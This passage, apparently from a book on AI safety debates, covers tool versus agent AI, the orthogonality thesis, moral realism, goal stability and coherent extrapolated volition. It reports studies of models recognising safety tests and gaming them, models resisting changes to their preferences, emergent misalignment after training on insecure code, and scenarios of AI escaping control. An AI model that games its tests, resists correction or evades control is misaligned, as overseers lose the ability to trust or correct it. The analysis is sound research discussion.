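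The complaint about the missing argument was fair. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had published most of the argument by then, but nobody had put its steps in order and defended each one. Goertzel's reply about human values is weaker, because children inherit human nature and machines don't. The worry about fragility is that a programmer who tries to write down human values, or a machine that tries to learn them, will leave out something that matters.

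Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a real machine depends on people's understanding of physics, which changes. Nobody knows how to turn "safe" or "Friendly" into a precise mathematical goal. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might allow such a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any AI able to run on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable.

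He proposed instead to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, and to study both their ethics and their thinking. These experiments would lead to a theory, and people could then decide whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race. In the meantime, he was more worried about nasty people misusing early systems than about a hard takeoff.

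In a LessWrong thread about the post *Ben Goertzel* (2010), one reader suggested that even an indifferent AI would have reason to keep people around. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the abler one can't do everything at once. Others answered that the principle assumes the abler party can't turn its partner into something more useful. If the matter and energy that sustain one human worker could run a machine that does a thousand times as much work, an indifferent AI would gain more by replacing the worker than by trading.

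Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, shared Goertzel's doubts about proof. Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, and in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he wouldn't recommend it. He imagined that the Institute had built a superintelligence and had what it believed was an airtight formal argument that the machine's goals were Friendly. A hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. Even then, he thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that switching the machine on would turn out about as badly as switching on an unfriendly AI.

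Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when people can't try them out and adjust them. He also quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who drew a comparison with cryptography. Cryptographers have worked for decades on proofs that their systems are secure, and they still discover that a proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of security. Friendliness looks harder to prove, and nobody has had decades to practise. Karnofsky added that the programmers might express their values correctly and find that those values led to catastrophe, or that the AI might have a flawed picture of the world that people discovered only after it had made large changes.

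The first reply in the thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* accepted that even the most dedicated team might fail, but said that not trying was worse because it almost guaranteed an unfriendly AI. This argument is sound. If careful work gives a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome and careless work gives 1 per cent, careful work is ten times as likely to succeed, even though 10 per cent is low. Karnofsky's estimate therefore counts against Friendliness theory only if some other approach does better. Other readers worried that an AI with almost the right goals could be worse than one that kills everybody. An AI that cares about people might keep them alive in misery if a crucial sign in its goals were reversed, whereas an indifferent AI would have no reason to do so.

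Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and a supporter of the Institute, had already given the main objection to learning by experiment. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011) records him saying that every form of hard takeoff was dangerous because people could neither correct its course nor reverse it. Goertzel's toddlers and butlers can teach people a lot about AI ethics, but the method fails if people first learn the most important lesson from a machine that is already too powerful to stop.

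### Tools and agents

Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build what he called a tool, a program like Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one. The user can reject that route or change the settings, and the program has no goal that would be served by tricking anyone into driving a particular way. A tool and an agent both work out which action would score highest on some measure, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it with an explanation. Programmers could therefore build a tool by leaving out the step that carries out the action, if they can separate it from the calculation.

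He believed that most software already worked this way and that a general AI could too. It could help so much with the theory of Friendliness that all earlier work on it would be unnecessary, and people could use it to test a goal system before giving it to an agent. He accepted that somebody might build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. But he thought a person that reckless would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security to prevent the launch. Because the Institute encouraged people to build Friendly agents, he concluded that its work would raise the risk of extinction if it affected that risk at all.

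Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, questioned how simple the tool would be. His example was Rubik's Cube, where researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. Nobody does this with the planning ability they were born with. A tool that could beat human experts at such problems would have to do original computer science and write new programs, so a great deal would happen inside it before it reported anything.

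The machine's report also causes problems. If the machine says that a certain DNA sequence will make a protein that cures cancer, nobody may be able to check. Its designers might then reward it for explanations that people understand. But a machine that chooses explanations by their effect on listeners is acting on those listeners, and a false explanation might lead to the result it scores most highly. Yudkowsky said that the instruction only to make suggestions was, "in the end, just more English", and that somebody would still have to turn it into mathematics that didn't go wrong. He thought this would take much the same experts as building a Friendly agent.

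He also denied that tools were the normal case. A computer reallocates memory without its owner's approval, and a car adjusts the fuel mixture without the driver's. Trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. People notice the software that requires their input and overlook the rest. Tallinn had pointed out in 2011 that a short "master" program could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the best next step and carrying out the answer. Karnofsky agreed that this was possible, but worried more about a person using the tool to gain control of the world.

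Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the scenario was too specific. Specialised AI might change the world or improve people's understanding of AI so much that earlier theories of Friendliness would be useless, or the distinction between intelligence and Friendliness might disappear in practice. For example, the only way to tell whether Apple's assistant Siri was intelligent was to see whether it helped people. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. If there is at most a 10 per cent chance that the distinction matters, and at most a 10 per cent chance that an AI built to be Friendly goes well, the chance that Friendliness theory is both needed and successful is at most about 1 per cent.

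Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, had expressed a similar doubt when he joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn. Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one that looked nothing like what they expected, and that trying to defuse it might set it off.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, answered that the case needed fewer assumptions than Karnofsky supposed. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people like, and that research could improve the odds. None of this requires a hard takeoff or a machine that rewrites its own code. This position is more defensible than the one in *Creating Friendly AI*, but it gives less reason to put Friendliness ahead of everything else. Muehlhauser also conceded many of Karnofsky's complaints about the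 organisation, and admitted that where Karnofsky was wrong about the arguments, the Institute had not answered him in clear writing.

Four years later Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, wrote that he now took the risk far more seriously. A longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then led, gives his reasons. In 2012 he had assumed that so few experts endorsed the Institute's arguments because they knew of strong objections. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked on AI and found that most of their colleagues were simply not interested. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, he expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead it received much praise, and the prominent researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a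 problem. Karnofsky found the criticisms unpersuasive, and he came across no AI researcher who used his own argument about tools.

The technology had changed too. Developers were making progress with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, and this seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. Karnofsky still thought the tool approach had potential, but he thought it more likely than before to prove infeasible.

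His new position was still quite different from Yudkowsky's. He accepted that the risk was real and that work on it could do a lot of good. But he continued to value trial and feedback highly, and thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws. None of his reasons for changing his mind makes a proof of Friendliness easier, and opaque neural networks make it harder.

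### Whether the effort would do more good elsewhere

A person can accept everything the Institute said about AI and still think that their time or money would do more good on another problem. Comparing problems requires estimating how much good it would do to solve each one (scale), how much of the problem extra effort would solve (tractability), and how few people are already working on it (neglect). Multiplying these estimates gives the value of one more person's work. The following example uses invented figures. Solving either problem is worth 1,000, and the tractability row shows the share of the problem that doubling the current effort would solve.

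| | Environment | Friendly AI, hopeful | Friendly AI, doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of solving it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share solved by doubling the effort | 10% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| People already at work | 1,000,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Value of one more person | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

On the hopeful figures, one more person does 50 times as much good in Friendly AI as in environmental work, even though Friendly AI is a thousand times less tractable. On the doubtful figures, that person does half as much good as they would in environmental work. A lack of people in a field is a good reason to enter it only if newcomers can make some progress.

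Yudkowsky told John Baez, a mathematical physicist, that environmental work would waste his talents, since millions of bright people were already doing it. In *What To Do*, Baez (2011) said he would be happy to leave environmental problems to others, but that this seemed less and less tenable the more he studied them, especially when so many people were already leaving them to others. He had started the Azimuth Project, and part of his work for it was developing mathematics for understanding complex systems. He thought this approach was unconventional enough to add something new, although it might fail.

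This is a reasonable answer to the point about crowding. A million people may work on the environment, but very few of them work on the mathematics of networks, so the size of the whole field is a poor guide to what one mathematician can add. One LessWrong reader accused Baez of rationalizing, and another warned against assuming this of anyone who disagrees, since Baez might have estimated the probabilities differently. A third gave a better argument for AI, which was that people can find ways around most environmental problems, for example by turning to nuclear power when fossil fuels run out, but can't work around a runaway AI.

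Some of the Institute's supporters argued that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this argument, and so did Yudkowsky, who named the general problem "Pascal's Mugging", after Pascal's wager on the existence of God. If a big enough prize could outweigh any tiny probability, people would have to give their money to whoever promised the most. The figures need evidence behind them because nobody can tell a one-in-a-million share from a one-in-ten-thousand share by intuition, and that difference reverses the ranking, as the doubtful column shows.

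By 2016 Karnofsky was applying the three criteria to AI himself. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* rated its importance as extremely high, its neglectedness as high and its tractability as reasonable, and he planned to make it a major priority for the year. He had worried that the publicity around *Superintelligence* had ended the field's neglect just as he came to see the case for working on it. Because the criteria measure what one more person can add now, a field may stop deserving priority as it grows from 20 workers to thousands.

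In 2018, the philosopher Magnus Vinding, whose main concern is to reduce suffering, wrote *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a point-by-point reply to *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that people had not thought hard enough about what else they could do with the same effort, and that more of them should study how to choose priorities. He also thought the case for prioritizing AI conflated two meanings of "intelligence": cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals in general.

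Vinding doubted that clever software would lead to runaway growth. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, he said, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. Most machines already run at 15 to 40 per cent of the greatest efficiency physics allows, so nobody can double their efficiency more than a couple of times. Building more machines takes energy and materials as well as thought. Computing power had grown exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed steady or declined slightly. He also accused advocates of switching between the modest claim that biological humans will probably not control the distant future and the much stronger claim that the goals of a few AI systems will determine it.

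The distinction is a useful objection to inferring power directly from intelligence. But physical limits on engines don't protect people from an AI that takes control of the engines they already have. Vinding also doubted that learning by trial and error would bring machines much closer to the full range of human abilities. That part of his case is now much weaker, because AI systems prove famous open conjectures in mathematics and often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

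### What building has taught so far

AI has improved over years, through many systems, each somewhat better than the last. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models at or near the front, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. Firms learn from one another's papers, hire one another's staff and train models on the outputs of rivals' models. This is much closer to what Hanson and Hibbard expected than to a seed AI that leaves everyone behind in days. Hibbard was also right about who would own the most powerful systems.

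Karnofsky's prediction about tools has proved less accurate. Companies started with programs that mainly answered questions, but they now sell agents that write and run code and do long tasks with little supervision. Customers want finished work, and an agent that stops for approval at every step is slower and costs more to use.

The gradual pace so far doesn't show that a hard takeoff won't happen later. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what happens when AI does the work of improving AI, and AI is only now beginning to do that work. It writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. If that speeds up progress enough, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does today.

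The methods developers use to make models behave well have come mostly from work on real models, as Goertzel said they should. Trial and error works best on failures that people have already identified and can measure, because they can see whether each attempt improves the score. But training that improves a model's behaviour on a test may not change what it does in other situations.

A mistake of this kind matters less while people can find a failure and retrain the model. It matters most for a system that they can't correct, and tests provide little evidence about such a system unless it will face situations like those in the tests. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent. Over a million similar decisions, that still allows up to 3,000 failures. Developers can tolerate these if each one is small and they can repair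 the model afterwards, but not if a single failure is enough for the system to escape their control. If the system can tell a trial from a real opportunity, the 0.3 per cent limit applies only to its behaviour in trials.

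## Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

Developers would not need to test for bad behaviour if any system clever enough to escape their control were bound to have good goals. The young Yudkowsky was certain that such a system would have good goals, and Petersen thinks there is a fair chance that it would. The case for putting Friendly AI first holds only if nobody can count on this. People who make that case usually cite the orthogonality thesis, and often take it to prove more than it does.

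### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a mind can use to pursue any goal. In his view, nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, so a superintelligence might devote itself to curing disease or to counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island.

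He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, but neither exception concerns morality.

The thesis concerns only what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy, even for people who knew how to build one. The thesis also does not imply anything about which goals the machines people build will have. A pack of cards can be in an astronomical number of orders, but a new pack is sorted because the manufacturer sorted it.

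The case for putting Friendliness first requires that the minds people are going to build have a substantial chance of ending up with bad goals if nobody works on the problem. The mere possibility of a bad superintelligence was enough to refute the young Yudkowsky, but it isn't enough to establish this priority. In the earlier comparison of rushing and preparing, q was the chance that a new mind acts on what matters. If the orthogonality thesis is true, q doesn't have to be 1, but it could still be 0.999. Work on the machine's goals could then reduce the chance of failure by at most one in a thousand, and nobody should accept a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe to do that work.

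Bostrom's point that simple, worthless goals are easier to build in than human values supports this claim better than counting possible goals does. Some people argue that only a small fraction of possible goals would leave human beings alive and well, so a goal picked at random would almost certainly be bad. But developers don't pick at random. Nearly all of them want a machine that does what people ask without hurting anyone, and they discard many that don't. The count therefore matters only to the extent that their methods fail.

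Bostrom also discusses ways to predict what a superintelligence will want, some of which depend on how it was created. If competent designers choose a goal and make it stable, the machine will pursue that goal. A human brain copied into a computer may keep the original person's motives, though the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Today's AI systems aren't copies of anyone, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their goals aren't random either. Only experiments can show how much of human morality they pick up.

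Most people who cite the orthogonality thesis fear AI, but anyone who hopes to build a Friendly AI also needs something like it to be true. If every highly intelligent mind had to arrive at the same goal, designers could not choose which goal to give it.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it is a reason to fear superintelligence. They reduce the usual argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the thesis itself, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each.

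A machine that nobody can control would need general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human abilities at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching goals one already has. Human beings can reflect on their goals and give them up. Müller and Cannon argue that even somebody brought up to care only about paperclips could reconsider, so a mind that exceeds human beings in every respect should be able to do the same.

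Müller and Cannon dispute the claim that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough by itself. They note that programs already play Go far better than any human and threaten nobody, because they consider only the board. A dangerous Go program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They compare today's programs to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, and the dangerous one to a general, who has to work out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a program able to think of robbing a bank should also be able to think that promises matter, or that some things are more important than winning at Go, and that it is arbitrary to assume it would have only the frightening thoughts.

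Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a superintelligence could certainly consider whether killing everybody is bad, but might not conclude that it is. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the only thing that counts as bad for a Go program is winning fewer games, then killing everybody is not bad as long as the number of wins stays the same. A very clever program would see this and so would not come to believe that killing everybody is bad.

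Häggström adds that a machine reflecting on its goal would judge other goals by the one it already has, so a paperclip maximizer would almost always keep its goal. He thinks people seem more open-minded partly because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, and so try out one after another.

This is a good answer to the charge about the two senses. All the frightening thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list help the program win at Go, so it has a reason to act on them that it doesn't have for the others. A human bank robber also looks beyond the immediate task without becoming a better person. But the answer depends heavily on what "bad" means. If some things are bad whatever anyone's goals are, a sufficiently intelligent mind might find that out. Häggström admits that this could defeat his argument, and that his reasoning was a little circular because he assumed from the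 start that a machine can have a fixed final goal.

Müller and Cannon consider whether a machine could see that its goal is wrong and have no motive to change it. They doubt this is possible, and ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be a danger to anyone. But the Go program lacks only a moral motive, and has all the motivation it needs to win at Go.

They also grant that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. Preventing that damage would require care over the machine's goals. So even if Müller and Cannon are right about superintelligence, much of the case for Friendliness still holds.

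### When moral truth would be enough

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Someone who learns that a bottle contains poison will usually leave it alone, but only because she wants to live. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and carry on as before. Immanuel Kant thought that reason alone gives people motives to act morally, so a more rational being would also be more moral.

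The philosopher David Chalmers brought this old dispute into the debate about AI in 2010. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of his article posted on the forum LessWrong, explains that if Kant was right, people will have less control over a superintelligent machine's values, but the machine will have better values the more rational it is. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but wasn't sure. Even if Kant was right, a more powerful machine might not have better values, because the kind of reason Kant had in mind may involve more than the skill at planning that makes a machine powerful.

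Häggström shows that moral realism, the view that moral truths exist regardless of what anybody thinks, is not enough to make a superintelligence behave well. Any sufficiently intelligent mind would also have to discover those truths and act on them, as in the argument from the effective altruism forums.

| Are there moral truths? | Would any superintelligence discover them? | Would it then act on them? | Is work on its goals still needed? |
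|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Yes |
| Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No, for someone who wants only what is right |

Kant's view belongs in the bottom row if what he meant by reason comes with intelligence. Hume's view rules that row out, unless every intelligent mind happens to start with a desire to do what is right.

Rejecting Hume's view doesn't by itself lead to the bottom row either. Bostrom notes that a moral belief might produce some motivation in every mind and still lose to a stronger desire. A man may know that he ought to visit a sick friend, feel some desire to go, and still stay home to watch football. A mind might also be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty people need to grasp moral truths, or be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

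Häggström calls the combination in the bottom row the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Someone who gives each of the three claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the ones before it are true, should give the whole combination about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In the earlier example, once q was above 0.9, rushing was the better choice whatever preparation could achieve. To reach 0.9 through these three claims alone, a person would need to be nearly 97 per cent sure of each. Philosophers have long disagreed about all three, so that much confidence is hard to justify.

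Even the bottom row doesn't guarantee human survival. Häggström notes that if the moral truth is that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence acting on it would turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) draws a stranger conclusion from the same possibility. A superintelligence designed to be friendly might come to see that human beings don't matter and reluctantly set them aside for some higher purpose. The post warns that if superior reason leads to non-human values, trying to engineer friendliness could leave people worse off than leaving the machine alone. It is hard to see why it would. If reason overrides whatever the designers put in, their work is wasted but does no harm. It could do harm only if part of what they put in survived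 in a distorted form, and in that case reason has not fully overridden it and the quality of their work still matters.

### Knowing without caring

The third row of the table, in which a machine knows what is right and doesn't act on it, has a more everyday version that doesn't involve moral truths. Suppose someone asks a machine to make people happy, and it proposes to drug them. A common response is that no machine could be clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to understand the request. The argument is that a machine that doesn't understand what people mean is harmless, and one that does will do what they meant.

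This leaves out a machine that understands perfectly what people meant but isn't motivated to do it. A con artist often knows what his victims want better than their friends do, and uses that knowledge to rob them. A superintelligence would need to understand people's values very well to predict what they will say and do, and that understanding would help it please or deceive them, depending on its goals.

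Programmers would have trouble simply telling the seed AI that Yudkowsky had in mind to do what they mean, because they have to write its goal at the beginning, when it may not understand much of anything. They can't rely on its later intelligence to interpret what they wrote. By the time it knows what they should have written, it already has a goal and judges everything by that goal. An instruction to become Friendly once it is clever enough doesn't help unless the machine starts with some way of telling which changes would make it Friendlier.

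Modern AI has made one part of this problem easier. A language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT gets a good idea of what people mean by "honest" or "cruel" from human writing, before its developers train it to behave in any particular way, so they don't need to define these words in code. They still have to give it the goal of being honest, because the same understanding of honesty could also help it lie well.

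### Whether goals would last

In February 2002 a member of the Extropians list posting as Zero Powers objected that "friendliness cannot be imposed on one's superior". Powers's example was human genes. They gave people a desire for sex because sex led to children, and for a long time greater human intelligence helped the genes spread. Eventually people became intelligent enough to have sex without having children. Powers expected a superintelligence to get around its makers' goals in the same way.

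Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, replied that people resist evolution with abilities that evolution gave them. Humans evolved to argue about one another's motives and about right and wrong, so they can adopt new moral views. They now have far more moral arguments than their ancestors had, and contraception lets them pursue what they want without serving the reason evolution made them want it. A machine could not choose new moralities unless someone designed it to. He feared that without this ability, the machine's goals would be absolutely stable, even where everyone could see that they were stupid or wrong.

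The comparison with genes also supports a different conclusion from the one Powers drew. Hardly anybody ever had a desire to spread their genes, so people who use contraception have not abandoned one. They wanted sex, affection and sometimes children, and they still do. Evolution selected for the spread of genes but produced creatures that wanted other things. This is a serious warning for developers who shape a machine by rewarding its results, because it too may end up with goals other than the one they selected for. But it gives no reason to think that a mind discards the goals it really has.

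Yudkowsky's Gandhi example gives a reason to think that a mind would keep its goals. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he expected readers to call this reasoning circular, and answered that it only means a mind needs a reason to change its goals. He wrote that he would not change his own philosophy at random either, though it had changed and improved over the years while remaining altruistic. He conceded that whether a Friendly AI's changing philosophy would reliably stay Friendly was a separate question, and in a way the subject of the whole work.

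A mind that protects its goals will also protect any mistake in them. So in the 2002 message Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should treat its current goals as a best guess at what its programmers were trying to describe. If a programmer says "Oops", the AI then has evidence that its guess was wrong and a reason to revise it. This is hard to build. If the AI is too sure of its guess, it will keep the programmers' errors forever, and if it is too ready to revise, a dishonest programmer or anyone with a clever argument could talk it into anything.

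Bostrom also lists several situations in which an ordinary goal-seeking agent would change its own goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it in a deal. It might change its goals because others will reward or punish it for having certain ones, or because it already wants to become a particular kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. Or it might delete part of a very complicated goal because that part will hardly ever matter and takes up too much storage.

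Häggström gives an extreme example. A stronger AI captures a paperclip maximizer, reads its code and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and look after a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, the highest mountain in Sweden. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites itself. It ends up with a better goal, but only because its captor happened to have one. The captor could have used the same threat and reward to make it care about staples. Of all these cases, only the agent that wanted to become compassionate moves towards the good because of its own wish, and somebody would first have had to give it that wish.

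Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with picturing an AI that revises its goal as following a path through all the goals it could have. The path may eventually settle somewhere, and it can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right. If the Tall Order is right, every path leads to the same place. A third possibility is that there are a moderate number of resting places, like valleys in hilly country, where a ball rolls into whichever valley it starts above. A roughly right starting goal would then be enough, but designers would still have to know which valleys are good and start the AI above one of them.

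### What language models show

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences and whether more capable models have better ones. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which event each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would not distort the results.

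They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain each model's choices. Every outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is the function that turns a distance along the bell curve into a probability. For example, if x averages 1, y averages 0 and the square root comes to 1, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If a model's answers are a jumble, no set of numbers will predict them well.

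The numbers fitted better for more capable models. One sign of jumbled preferences is a cycle, in which a model prefers a parrot to a holiday, a holiday to a bicycle, and a bicycle to a parrot. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of such sets of three, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest in more than 60 per cent of cases.

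More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because their training data overlap, which would make the similarity weak evidence for moral convergence. The shared preferences also seem unlikely to come from greater moral insight. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

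The other results were mixed. More capable models more strongly opposed AIs gaining power by force, although a few capable ones did not. They were also less willing to accept a future in which their preferences, especially their strong ones, had changed. The Gandhi argument would lead us to expect this for bad preferences as well as good ones, but the experiment did not show any model resisting a change.

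A model's answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of how it will act, though. The figure about American and Japanese lives comes from curves fitted to many separate choices, and a model may deny having this preference if asked directly. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for deception, says that current models do not really pursue coherent goals across contexts. A model can give consistent answers about parrots and paintings without acting to bring about what it prefers. The study suggests that greater ability makes preferences more orderly, but it gives little sign that greater ability makes them reliably better.

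In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered, without comment or warning, with code that contained security holes. They expected the model to learn to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80 per cent of the time. Unexpectedly, it also began to say that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested a hired killer to a user who was fed up with her husband. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, it gave answers of this kind 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

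The researchers ran comparisons to find the cause. A model trained in the same way on secure code did not change like this. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code with the requests rewritten so that the user asked for security holes, for example to teach a class. Since the insecure code was identical, the difference seems to lie in what the examples suggest about the intentions of whoever is answering. A programmer who slips a security hole into a stranger's software probably means harm, and the model may have learned to answer other questions as such a person would.

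The two versions of GPT-4o owe nearly all of their abilities to the same training, because six thousand pieces of code can't account for most of them. But the two behaved very differently on moral questions. This result is much more relevant to the claim about likelihood than a thought experiment about paperclips, because it shows that developers can unintentionally make a capable system behave badly with an ordinary training method.

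Greater ability did not protect the models. Betley and colleagues found almost no such effect in weaker models, while the more capable GPT-4.1 gave bad answers about half the time. Perhaps more capable models generalize more broadly from the same examples. The effect appeared only after the bad training, so it doesn't mean that more capable models are worse to begin with.

The experiment also counts against the strict view that goals and abilities vary freely, at least for this kind of machine. When the model learned to write bad code, it picked up other bad habits too, presumably because they go together in the human writing it learned from. If good habits also come in groups, developers may be able to teach good conduct without covering every situation, though the same tendency makes a small mistake in training more dangerous.

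Good behaviour in tests is getting harder to interpret, which makes it difficult to know whether models behave more ethically as they become more capable. OpenAI describes models that reason about how a test or training exercise will score them, and calls this metagaming. Sometimes a model correctly works out that it is in a safety test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following any instruction, including a dangerous one. After training meant to improve the models' abilities, their reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers found it difficult to say whether a model thought it was in training. A more capable model that scores better may have better values, or it may be better at guessing what the testers want.

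None of these studies can show what minds in general are like, because all the models learned from human writing and developers then trained most of them to be helpful. Generalising from them is like studying only dogs to learn about all possible animals. Whether a model's answer is kind or murderous, it may reflect the text the model learned from. To find out what intelligence itself contributes, researchers would have to raise a system's ability while keeping everything else about its training the same. In practice, larger models have usually also been trained on more human text, and their developers have often worked harder on their behaviour.

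For deciding what to work on, though, the minds that people will actually build matter more than all possible minds, and today's models are the closest to them that anyone can study. How close depends on how developers build the next ones. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence much more powerful ones later, even though OpenAI writes its guidelines for models at most three months ahead and Anthropic expects to revise its own. If that is right, some of what researchers learn about present models will carry over, and so will some of the mistakes. But if developers come to rely mainly on rewarding machines for results, and much less on human writing, the machines may have less human morality to build on, and the good behaviour of today's models will be a poor guide to how later ones behave.

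## Whether aiming at human values would miss the greater good

If developers can't rely on intelligence to supply good goals, they have to choose the goals themselves, and choosing human values might miss the greater good. A machine that served humans perfectly might still neglect animals and digital minds, or act forever on moral views that later generations would find appalling. How likely this is depends on exactly which goals its developers give it.

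### From perfect Friendliness to extrapolated volition

*Creating Friendly AI* starts by describing a perfect design, before considering compromises. Yudkowsky imagines a planet whose people have bitter political fights over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side really had fewer accidents, whatever its programmers believed. A "truly perfect" one would also remove any worry that "what's needed isn't 'Friendliness' at all". If a later researcher found a better approach based on an utterly different philosophy, the machine would redesign itself to follow it.

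A machine like that could hardly miss the greater good by being too narrow. But Yudkowsky was describing a machine he wanted, and he had no design for it. He also noted that a machine open to philosophical argument might have a more fragile morality.

Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) set out a more definite target in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He began with an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Somebody who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

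Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. A superintelligence would model people's minds, predict what they would want under better conditions, and act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". Fred only needs to know more, but thinking faster would help someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and who would see a much simpler way after another week's thought.

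The machine should also predict what people would want if they "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. People form their views by living and arguing with one another, so the machine should predict what they would want if they "had grown up farther together", rather than what each would conclude alone.

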